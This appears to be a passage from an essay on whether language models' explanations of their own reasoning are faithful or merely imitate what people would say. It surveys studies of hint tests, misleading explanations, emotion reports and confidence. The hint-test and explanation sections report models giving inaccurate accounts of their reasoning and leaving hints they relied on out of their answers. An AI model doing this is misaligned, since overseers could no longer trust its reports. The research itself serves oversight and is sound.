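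These correlations are uncertain because each compares averages for only five facts, so one unusual fact could change it a lot. Averages can also hide individuals who knew their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admit that the causes they studied were often only partial, so a participant who named another cause may have been right. Some people may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that similarity between observers and subjects is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own thinking, and two people can indeed reach the same answer in different ways. The dispute continued for years, and *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as a rich source of data.

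### Comparing the model with an outside observer

Nisbett and Wilson's proposed standard holds up fairly well against these criticisms. They would credit people with awareness of a cause only if those people report it more accurately than observers who have a general description of the situation.

Suppose the bank's auditor has tested 1,000 rejected files and found that income decided 900 of them and the postcode 100. A loan model that always gives "income" as the reason scores 90%. An outsider who knows how banks work but has never seen the model would give the same answers, so this score doesn't show that the model knows anything about itself. A direct translator would score 100%, gaining the extra 10 points on the 100 distinguishing questions, where the expected answer is wrong.

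The auditor has to score both the model's answers and the outsider's against ground truth. If the auditor only checked whether the two agreed, a truthful model would look like a human simulator in all 900 income files, and a model that named reasons at random would get credit whenever it disagreed with the outsider.

A tie is hard to interpret. In three of the four rows above, the readers and the observers both did about as badly as possible. Such a tie shows that the reports were useless, but not whether the readers had the relevant information and failed to use it. When both score near the maximum, as with intelligence, the readers may have looked inward or relied on common knowledge. A clear lead over the observer is more informative, but evaluators can only find one on questions that the observer gets wrong and a truthful reporter could get right. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav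 et al., 2026) found that models, on average, predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, but on one of the four tasks nearly every model scored above 90%, which left little room for a lead.

The comparison with an observer must also be fair. For a language model, the natural observer is another model with the same transcripts and the same amount of training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets a stricter standard, an observer with nearly identical internal knowledge. But a much simpler observer may be enough. Earlier researchers had derived labels from a model's own activations and treated its success at predicting them as introspection. Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers only the input text, converted to numbers but not yet processed by the network, and the classifiers predicted the labels as well as the model did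 or better, so the model could have based its answers entirely on the input text.

### Self-consistency, causality and privileged access

Belinda Li's definition of introspection has three requirements: self-consistency, causality and privileged access. Self-consistency means that the model accurately describes its behaviour or internal mechanisms. Causality means that the description and the thing described change together. If developers retrain a loan model to ignore postcodes, its explanations should stop citing them. Li also wants the reverse, so that if they train the model to say it ignores postcodes, it starts ignoring them. Privileged access means that the model describes itself better than an outside observer could, where the observer is another model with equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

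A human simulator always fails privileged access. Its answers depend on public text and general knowledge of people, so another model that knew people equally well would give the same ones. It fails causality whenever the cause changes without affecting the text, as with the two versions of the loan model that declined the same file. It fails self-consistency only some of the time, because its answers are accurate wherever people's expectations are correct, as they are for 900 of the 1,000 files in the example above.

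A model that fails to show privileged access isn't necessarily a human simulator. If its behaviour is simple enough for an outsider to predict perfectly, even a direct translator can't do better. Causality is a more direct check, because the auditor can change the cause and see whether the explanation changes too. But a footnote in Li's essay acknowledges Sam Marks's objection that the retraining might damage whatever mechanism produces the explanations. An unchanged explanation would then be a side effect of the test. Li concedes that it may be impossible to guarantee causality under every kind of training.

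Singh and colleagues think even privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal state passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably without representing the state as its own. They want evidence of a separate mechanism that represents the model's internal states. The printing rule would be enough for the narrower purpose of ruling out a human simulator, because its output depends on the internal state, not on anyone's expectations.

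### Hard cases

When income really did determine the decision on a file, a human simulator gives a faithful explanation without consulting the cause. "Human simulator" therefore describes a reporter across many cases, and one true answer can't show that a reporter isn't one. Nisbett and Wilson likewise treat accurate human explanations as ordinary causal beliefs that happen to be correct.

The case is harder if the model decides by imitating a person. Marks and colleagues hold that assistants work largely by playing human-like characters. If the network reaches "decline" by working out what a careful loan officer would do, and such an officer would go by income, then "the income was too low" may describe the computation quite well. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares a role-playing model to the author of a fictional diary, which can't show what went on in the author's head, however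 introspective it reads. That is a good reason not to trust the self-report by itself, but the character's reasons still matter because here the character also makes the decision. The auditor can test the stated reason by raising the income and seeing whether the decision changes.

A network that imitates people closely can still give a false report of its reasons. Real loan officers may be swayed by an applicant's address and sincerely believe that they went by income. A network imitating them could copy both the bias and the mistaken explanation. Its report would then accurately give the reasons the simulated officer believes in, but be wrong about what caused the decision.

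The computation may also have no good description in human terms. The decision might depend on thousands of small influences, or on a pattern that mixes the postcode with the layout of the form. Belinda Li notes that parts of a network often stand for different things in different contexts, and that people may need new vocabulary for what models compute. She also suggests training models to behave in ways that short explanations can describe. Even without such training, some questions have true answers whatever the mechanism is. One is whether another postcode would have changed the decision, though there may be no true answer to what the postcode meant to the model. If no single item decided the case, a truthful reporter would have to say so, while a human simulator would still pick the most respectable item.

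### Whether there is anything to report

Some philosophers object to the whole idea of a model reporting on itself. Zakharova argues that introspection needs a lasting subject whose states are its own, and that a language model has none. She cites Jonathan Birch's point that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event and that different data centres may handle different steps. She also argues that genuine introspection cannot be mistaken about whose state it is. Gemini's guess about its temperature allows that mistake, because it was based on text that could also have supported a guess about another system.

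Her point about text fits the temperature case well and agrees with the observer test, since an observer can use the same public evidence. It is a weaker objection to a report that draws on the model's activations. Within a conversation, the activations carried over from earlier words provide some continuity by connecting a decision to its explanation, though this is much less than a lasting self.

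Other philosophers require less of introspection. Kammerer and Frankish, Zakharova's main opponents, define it as a system's representing its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan replace "mental states" with "internal states", so that their definition doesn't assume consciousness. Zakharova replies that under such definitions ordinary self-regulation counts as introspection, so they explain little. She may be right about the word, but the auditor's question about the postcode doesn't depend on it, because the auditor is asking whether the explanation names what changed the output.

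The objection matters much more for questions such as whether a model minds being shut down. If the model has no state that counts as minding, the true answer is that there is nothing to report, and any distress it claims has another source. But a model could copy a denial from people as easily as a claim of distress, and evaluators have no ground truth to check either answer against.

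## How the failure appears in different domains

Models give human-sounding answers both when asked how they did a sum and when asked whether they mind being shut down, but the first answer is much easier to check. Evaluators can show that such answers are false in some domains but not in others. Even when they can show that an answer is false, human simulation is not always the best explanation for it.

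### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school:

- 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1
- 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95

The researchers also traced what the network had computed. They broke its activations down into features and followed which features strengthened others on the way to "95". Two paths ran side by side:

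- rough size: about 36 + about 60 gives about 92
- last digit: a number ending in 6 + a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so in this account the two partial results are enough to determine the answer without carrying a 1.

The researchers traced the answer inside the conversation where the model explained itself, and found the same features there as for the bare sum. They also tested whether the last-digit features do the adding. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in other texts, such as a citation where the model has to predict the year from a journal's volume number. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The trace is incomplete because the method misses some of what happens in attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier words to draw on.

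Human simulation explains this case well. A model learns to add because training rewards correct sums, but it learns to explain addition from people's explanations, so its explanation need not match its method. A person who had never seen the network would have guessed the same explanation. Sycophancy seems unlikely because nobody hinted at a preferred answer, and the model had no obvious reason to lie about addition. It also had the words to describe its method, since "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" is ordinary English.

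The computation that produced the explanation may have had no information about the two paths, though, and the trace doesn't show whether it did. The question was also slightly ambiguous, because a teacher who asks "how did you get that?" often wants a valid method, and the model may have been answering that question. This is one sum in a model that Anthropic has long since replaced, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

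### Hints in the prompt

Tracing a network takes specialist work for every example, so most tests of explanations change the prompt instead. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations, which were chains of thought (step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer). Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought.

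Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models. He ran 498 questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. If a model switched to that option, he counted its answer as influenced by the hint and used another model to classify whether the reasoning openly relied on it.

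| Model | Tested by | Admitted the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Young | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 36 points. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge counted more responses as admissions, and that the provider may have updated the model. When he replaced the judge with keyword matching backed by a panel of three models, the score for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within a study but are weak evidence of how honest any one of them is.

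The scores also depended on the hint. Models admitted using an answer key obtained through unauthorised access in 79.4% of cases, but a professor's opinion in only 53.9%. They were least likely to admit being influenced by a note saying they had picked the same option in an earlier conversation, at 35.5%. Some of those cases may be noise, because Young ran each version of a question once, and a model that switched answers for an unrelated reason counts as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, moved about 3% of answers to the target. The earlier-conversation note moved about 11%, so noise could account for as much as a quarter of its cases.

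Models admitted using the stolen answer key more often than any other hint, although one would expect them to hide it most if they copied what people say about themselves. This may be partly because the hint included an instruction to use the information, which makes it hard to ignore in the reasoning. A professor's opinion is easier to leave out because written solutions to exam questions argue from the subject matter and rarely mention who suggested the answer. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 admitted 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That fits the same explanation, since a model with a correct answer can give the textbook reason for it.

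Using a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Ignorance can't explain these omissions, because the information was in plain text a few lines earlier. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since the prompt told the models only to select an option, and a bare answer isn't a false explanation. But a user who reads only such an answer learns nothing about the hint.

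Commercial models also often fail to mention hints that affect their answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) put wrong hints into medical questions, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini switched to the hinted answer in 72% to 82% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the wrong-hint cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

### Hint tests on newer models

Hint tests work only if the hint changes the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is becoming rare in the best models. In their online summary, they go further and say that the test no longer works. They write there that Claude Opus 4 began reliably ignoring such hints and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The medical results suggest that their stronger claim is too sweeping, and OpenAI still included hint-based tests in its system cards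 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

Researchers can also look for influences other than planted hints. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that, across the models it tested, the models' own values swayed their answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. It also lists cases in which Anthropic's training accidentally scored the chain of thought, including 7.8% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.7. Rewarding visible reasoning can train a model to produce reasoning that looks good, much as human ratings encourage explanations that sound right.

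Outsiders find the newest commercial models especially hard to test because their providers hide the reasoning. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) is mainly about training that makes models better at reporting what influenced their answers, but it also tested models including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026. The evaluators placed answer keys or, for comparison, neutral notes in the system prompt, but could score only the models' visible answers. In Young's experiments, most of the admissions were missing from the visible answers.

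As with the unmentioned gender bias in loan decisions, these tests show that the hint influenced the answer, but not why the model didn't mention it. Human simulation is one plausible explanation. Another is that the model has learned that graders dislike answers that rely on a hint.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues instead start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on similar inputs. If a loan model's explanation attributes a rejection to the applicant's income, an observer should expect approval at a higher income and the same decision with a new postcode. The measure therefore credits explanations for what they reveal about the model's behavior, whereas hint tests only count failures.

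First, a model answers a question and explains the answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation, and predicts what the first model will do on a slightly different case. It then reads the explanation and predicts again. If A₀ is its accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

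If the predictor gets 70% of the loan decisions right without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have added 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five predictors. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. In most datasets, the paired cases differed in at most two facts. Both cases were real, which avoids the strange combinations that invented changes can produce. Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

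This is good evidence that self-explanations are useful, but a human simulator could also score well. If the loan model bases its decision on income in 900 of 1,000 files, the stock answer "income" will usually help the predictor. To see how much of the gain came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. So explanations from another model, with no access to the first one, provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

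The remaining tenth held for all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. A reasoning model might get its advantage from its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. In their online summary, they add that a model may have learned facts about itself during training. The comparison is also an easier test than a strict definition of privileged access requires, because the outside models had only reached the same answer and had not studied the first model's other decisions. An outside model that had studied them might eliminate the advantage.

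Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction, which their online summary calls "egregious unfaithfulness". The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

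That explanation sounds like a clear case of human simulation, because people often defend inaction in these terms and would be embarrassed to cite gender. But most failures didn't follow this pattern. When predicting income, models were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the relevant facts, rather than covering up bias. Some models also answer inconsistently, so even a perfect explanation couldn't predict every decision. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

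The type of question affected NSG more than the model did. NSG averaged 42.8% for diabetes questions and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. People can justify a moral choice with many respectable principles, but those principles are poor predictors of what these models did.

### Feelings, preferences and consciousness

Human writing contains even more ready-made answers about feelings than about moral choices. For this reason, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) considers language models especially unsuited to giving trustworthy self-reports. No counterfactual test can show that a model's statement "I'm frustrated" is false, because nobody has established what frustration in a network would be.

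Researchers can still check whether such reports respond to the right things. Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, without telling them that the task was impossible. With every action, the models had to describe their current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

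In half of the main runs, the models also had a tool described as resetting their internal state and clearing "processing strain", but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. In the other half, they had a neutral tool that reported that the system was running normally. The table shows how the rating changed between the use of a tool and the next action.

| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
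|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Across the four models, ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the "reset". In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic", though it was no closer to finishing. The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have used the reset when their ratings were at a peak and would have fallen anyway. Ratings fell less after the neutral tool, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.1 rated its state at only about 2 before using the reset, so it had little room to improve.

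Szeider then varied the wording. The tool's description alone, followed by a neutral message, lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the full version. He also told the models that talk of strain was cosmetic and that they should report only on the task. Gemini and Grok still reported relief. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge the effect.

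The experiment kept the state of the task fixed, and all 200 runs failed. But reading about relief changes the network's activations, so its internal state was not fixed. Szeider therefore leaves open whether the models wrote what fits a story about relief, or whether the description changed some internal state that they then reported correctly, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

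Human simulation could explain these reports, because a person reading the transcript would expect a reset to bring relief. Ordinary inference could also explain them, since the system prompt asked for the model's "processing state" and a model that believed the tool's description had some reason to think that state had improved. The warning that the language was cosmetic removes much of that reason, so the results for Gemini and Grok are harder to explain by inference. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know the internal state independently of the report, for example by planting it themselves.

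Preferences are somewhat easier to check because evaluators can compare what a model says it prefers with what it chooses. This comparison can expose an inconsistent report, but it doesn't show that there is a feeling behind the choice. For example, Grok used the reset tool for 32.2% of its actions and the neutral tool for 10.0%, and the other three models also used the reset tool more. This could reflect a preference for relief, but it could also come from the tool's description, which instructed models to use it when they noticed strain, or from a model playing a frustrated person.

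Evaluators have no ground truth for reports of consciousness, so they could not directly score whether training a model on checkable questions had made those reports truthful, as Perez and Long hope it would.

### Confidence and knowledge

Evaluators can easily check whether a model can answer a factual question by asking it that question, but the model's reports about its own knowledge could still imitate what people say. For example, people say "I'm not sure" about obscure chemistry, and a model could learn to say so on the same questions without consulting any internal sign of its own uncertainty.

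Ackerman, who presented his work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether models can detect their own uncertainty without asking them how sure they are. He borrows from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a test when unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions so that he knows which it gets right. It then sees how well an imaginary teammate did on 50 other questions. During the game, it tries to maximise the team's score by either answering each question or passing it to the teammate. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it would get wrong.

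A model could also pass on questions just because they look hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, and similar cues. He also asked the models whose token probabilities were available to estimate how many college-educated people would know each answer. A human simulator would use something close to this estimate, so any link that remains after controlling for it is better evidence of self-knowledge.

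Many of the models still passed more often on questions they had got wrong, but the link was weak, at most about 0.3 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A more sensitive measure uses the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options instead of whether its answer was right. For example, a model that puts 30% on each of two options is less certain than one that puts 95% on a single option. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on this measure.

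Surface cues were often at least as good as the model's own uncertainty at predicting whether it would delegate a question. Nearly 30% of the cues that clearly affected delegation pushed the model the wrong way. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. This looks like human simulation, or at least like a general belief about difficulty that wasn't adjusted to the model's own abilities. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better teammate would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the question sets.

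Some models may have detected their own uncertainty but responded to it poorly. OpenAI's models tended not to pass, even to a strong teammate, which Ackerman attributes to a personality acquired in post-training. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices unprompted, but the explanations contradicted one another, and Ackerman suspects that no real internal signal guided them.

Ackerman's second experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has already answered and is told that its answer was wrong, but not what the answer was. It must then choose a different answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Even a small change in the prompt can change an answer, so he also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response was "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version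 and 50% in the game, it has gained 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, for a score of 0.375.

Many models scored above zero, but they could have done so by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman tested for these strategies in the 12 model versions whose probabilities are available. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of these strategies could explain. When these models changed their answer, they tended to move to their original second choice, as expected if they had worked out their first. Even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report on the project, found that firmer wording raised the rate of changed answers by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

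The newest model in these tests came out in August 2025. Newer models tended to do better in both games, so the results may understate what current models can do. The tests also measure choices, and a model that uses its uncertainty to choose might still describe that uncertainty badly.

Researchers have traced what causes Claude 3.5 Haiku to say "I don't know." Features that push the model to say it can't answer are active by default in conversations. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. With an unknown name, the default features stay active and the model says it doesn't know. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the familiarity features on a question about an unknown person, the model invented a sport for him. The model's "I don't know" therefore depended on an internal state, whereas a pure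 human simulator's answer would not.

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a language model gave a famous paper that he didn't write. The model apparently used the familiarity of his name as a signal that it had the answer. A self-report can therefore be based on the network's internal state and still be wrong, when that state tracks familiarity rather than knowledge.

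### How much ground truth each domain offers

Ground truth differs between these domains in what it covers and in how much work it takes to obtain.

| Domain | What evaluators can establish | What they need | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Much of the computation behind one answer | Access to activations and specialist work | Whether the explanation could have drawn on it |
| Reasons for an answer | Whether a change to the input changes the output | Repeated runs of the model | How the input had its effect |
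| Feelings and consciousness | Whether reports shift when the task has not changed | A controlled setting | Whether there is a state to report |
| Preferences | Whether statements match choices | Repeated choices | Whether anything felt lies behind the choices |
| Confidence and knowledge | Whether the model answers correctly | Questions with known answers | Which internal signal the model used |

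Reports of confidence have by far the most ground-truth data, because existing question sets supply thousands of correct answers and a computer can do the scoring. Reports of the reasons for an answer have the next most, since automated reruns can produce ground truth in bulk, but only for influences that someone thinks to vary. Reports about arithmetic have the fewest cases, because a specialist has to interpret each trace of the computation, though each case provides the most detail.

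Trainers can have many known answers but few distinguishing questions. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, so a model could sound fairly well calibrated by copying human doubts. Trainers would have to look for exceptions, such as the numerical questions that models skipped despite being good at them. With feelings, trainers don't know which answer is the exception. If they rewarded Claude for saying it was still frustrated after the fake reset, the answer would match the task but might be false about the model.

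## Why known answers should help, premise by premise

The argument for training models on checkable questions has four premises:

1. Some questions about a model have answers that evaluators can establish without asking it.
2. On some of these questions, the answer people would expect is wrong.
3. Training on them therefore penalises the human simulator.
4. The habit of answering truthfully carries over to questions that nobody can check.

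Perez and Long made the fullest case for applying this to self-reports. They proposed experiments but did not run them, and wrote that they were not confident the approach would work. The first three premises hold if trainers choose and label their questions well, but the last is much less certain.

### Questions with independent answers

Many of the training questions Perez and Long suggest are about what the model can do. How accurate is it on a given topic? What would it reply to a given question? Did it write this text? Can it take images as input, and would it do better with internet access? Others are about its internal processes. Does it check for wheels when deciding whether a picture shows a car? Which part of the prompt or training data most influenced its answer?

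The developer already knows whether the model accepts images, and a set of exam questions will show how accurate it is on a topic. To find out whether it checks for wheels, someone has to analyse the network. None of these answers depends on what the model says about itself, so premise 1 holds.

The answers can also go out of date. Belinda Li points out that training a model to explain itself may change the behaviour it is explaining. A loan model that has learned to report the influence of postcodes might start giving them less weight, and the auditor's old records would then be wrong. The auditor could rerun the tests throughout training or only occasionally, or keep the old records and hope the behaviour hasn't changed much.

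Training could even make a model's false report about its preferences true. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot both for saying that it enjoys talking about gardening and for being truthful. The chatbot can meet both demands only by enjoying talking about gardening. Its report would then be correct, but the developer would learn little from it about the model before training. Perez and Long note that this training pushes the chatbot only toward having the preference, so if the chatbot still denied having it, that would be some evidence that the original model lacked it too.

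### Questions that people get wrong

Distinguishing questions do exist. One is how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, because it did not use the method people would expect. But such questions may be a small part of any training set. Perez and Long admit that some of their questions require little or no introspection. A model asked whether it accepts images could answer correctly from what it learned in public documents about similar systems, without using any information from inside itself.

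Li gives the example of asking which words in a prompt mattered most. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the". She warns that without careful selection, most training questions could be this easy.

Trainers could find harder questions by giving every question to an outside model and keeping those it gets wrong. This would also collect mislabelled questions, because a sensible guess can disagree with a wrong label as well as with a surprising truth. If the loan model approved a file in one rerun by chance, the auditor would wrongly record the postcode as the deciding factor, and the outside model's correct answer, "income", would be marked as an error. The auditor should therefore rerun the selected files many more times than the rest.

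Perez and Long would also block other ways of getting the answer. They would remove text about the model's abilities and design from its training data, and limit how much it can write before answering so that it can't produce many sample answers and draw conclusions from them.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Take the auditor's 1,000 rejected files again, where income decided 900 and the postcode decided 100. The 100 postcode files are the distinguishing questions. Suppose the auditor's staff skip the rerun for 20 of them and write "income", because that is what they would expect. Training now compares each reporter with these labels:

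- The human simulator says "income" every time. It misses the 80 files labelled "postcode" and scores 92%.
- The direct translator gives the true cause every time. It misses the 20 mislabelled files and scores 98%.

The translator leads by 6 points, compared with 10 if every label were right. More generally, let d be the share of questions that are distinguishing, and m the share of those that carry the human answer by mistake. If all the other labels are correct, the translator's lead is

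d(1 − m) − dm = d(1 − 2m).

| Distinguishing questions in 1,000 | Of these, mislabelled | Simulator's misses | Translator's misses | Translator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 points |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 6 points |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 points |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 | −2 points |

With no distinguishing questions, the lead is zero however good the labels are. It turns negative once more than half of the distinguishing questions have the wrong label. In the last row, 94% of all labels are correct, yet training favours the human simulator. So trainers need to know how accurate the labels are on the distinguishing questions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly concludes that the best choice among several imperfect labellers depends on which of their errors the trained model adopts, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

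Software that finds bad labels may miss the problem. These tools typically train a model on the labels and flag any label that differs from the model's prediction, which works only if most labels are right. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, found errors so frequent and systematic that a model learned them as the correct convention and predicted them confidently, so the auditors had to review documents by hand. Likewise, if the bank's staff nearly always wrote "income" for postcode files, a model trained on their labels would predict "income" for those files too, and the software would not flag them.

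Even a lead of 6 points doesn't mean training will produce a direct translator, because another reporter could score higher than both. Suppose the staff skipped the rerun whenever a file was long. A reporter that says "income" for long files and gives the true cause for short ones would match all 1,000 labels. If the staff had skipped files at random, no such rule would exist, and a reporter could match the wrong labels only by memorising them.

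### Whether models copy their labellers' mistakes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens when a capable model learns from a less capable labeller. They trained small language models on correct labels and had them label new examples, then trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The small model (the supervisor) stands in for a human who can't fully judge the large model (the student). One failure they looked for was the human simulator, a student that learns to predict the labels its supervisor would give.

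Let W be the supervisor's accuracy, S the student's, and C the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

(S − W) / (C − W).

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of that gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of it.

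The students did copy some mistakes. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed noticeably more than that. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

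How much a student copied its supervisor's mistakes depended on how predictable they were. In a simplified test on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. The student ended up little better than the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, but became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random. They also mislabeled the longest texts, much like the bank's staff skipping long files, and students picked up those errors much faster than a real supervisor's errors.

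These results probably understate the harm that human mistakes can do. Nobody had trained the GPT-4 models to imitate small models, whereas pretraining teaches every language model to predict what people write. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that copying their human supervisors may be much easier for future models. This is a serious gap in the evidence for self-reports, because "income" is both the labellers' mistake and the answer the model has read most often.

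The same concern applies to their most successful remedy, a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), which studies supervisors with systematic biases, similarly proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. Both methods rely on the student's first answer being better than the label. If a loan model's first answer is "income", extra confidence will make the false report harder to remove.

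Later work explains why students improve on their supervisors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, for models that predict numbers, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. The student gains by not learning some of the supervisor's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines complementary knowledge as an explanation, meaning information the student already has and its supervisor lacks. A loan model could improve on its labels in this way only if some information about the postcode's influence is available to the computation that writes the explanation.

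A small test with real people was less encouraging. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labelled 48 examples of a task at which pretrained models are much better than people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% accurate, and a model prompted with them fell well short of what it could do. Consistency among labellers is poor evidence that trainers have ground truth. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between models trained by weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, and warns that confidently wrong labels do far more damage when the test questions differ from the training questions.

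### A reporter that is right only on familiar questions

Even if the auditor removes every labelling mistake, the loan model might become truthful only about loans. It could learn a routine for tracking which item in a file affected the decision, and use it whenever someone asks about a rejected application. A question about whether it minds being shut down would not trigger that routine, so the model would fall back on what people write about such things. This patchwork reporter involves no intent to deceive. It fits the training data as well as a direct translator does because both give the same answers to the training questions, which is also why the two reporters in the SmartVault had equal loss.

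Variety in the training questions should make such a patchwork less likely. For a model that has to report on its confidence, its neurons and its reasons, one general method might be simpler than a separate routine for each. Perez and Long similarly reason that a model that has learned what "uncertainty" means, and how to apply the word correctly to itself, might do the same with "desire".

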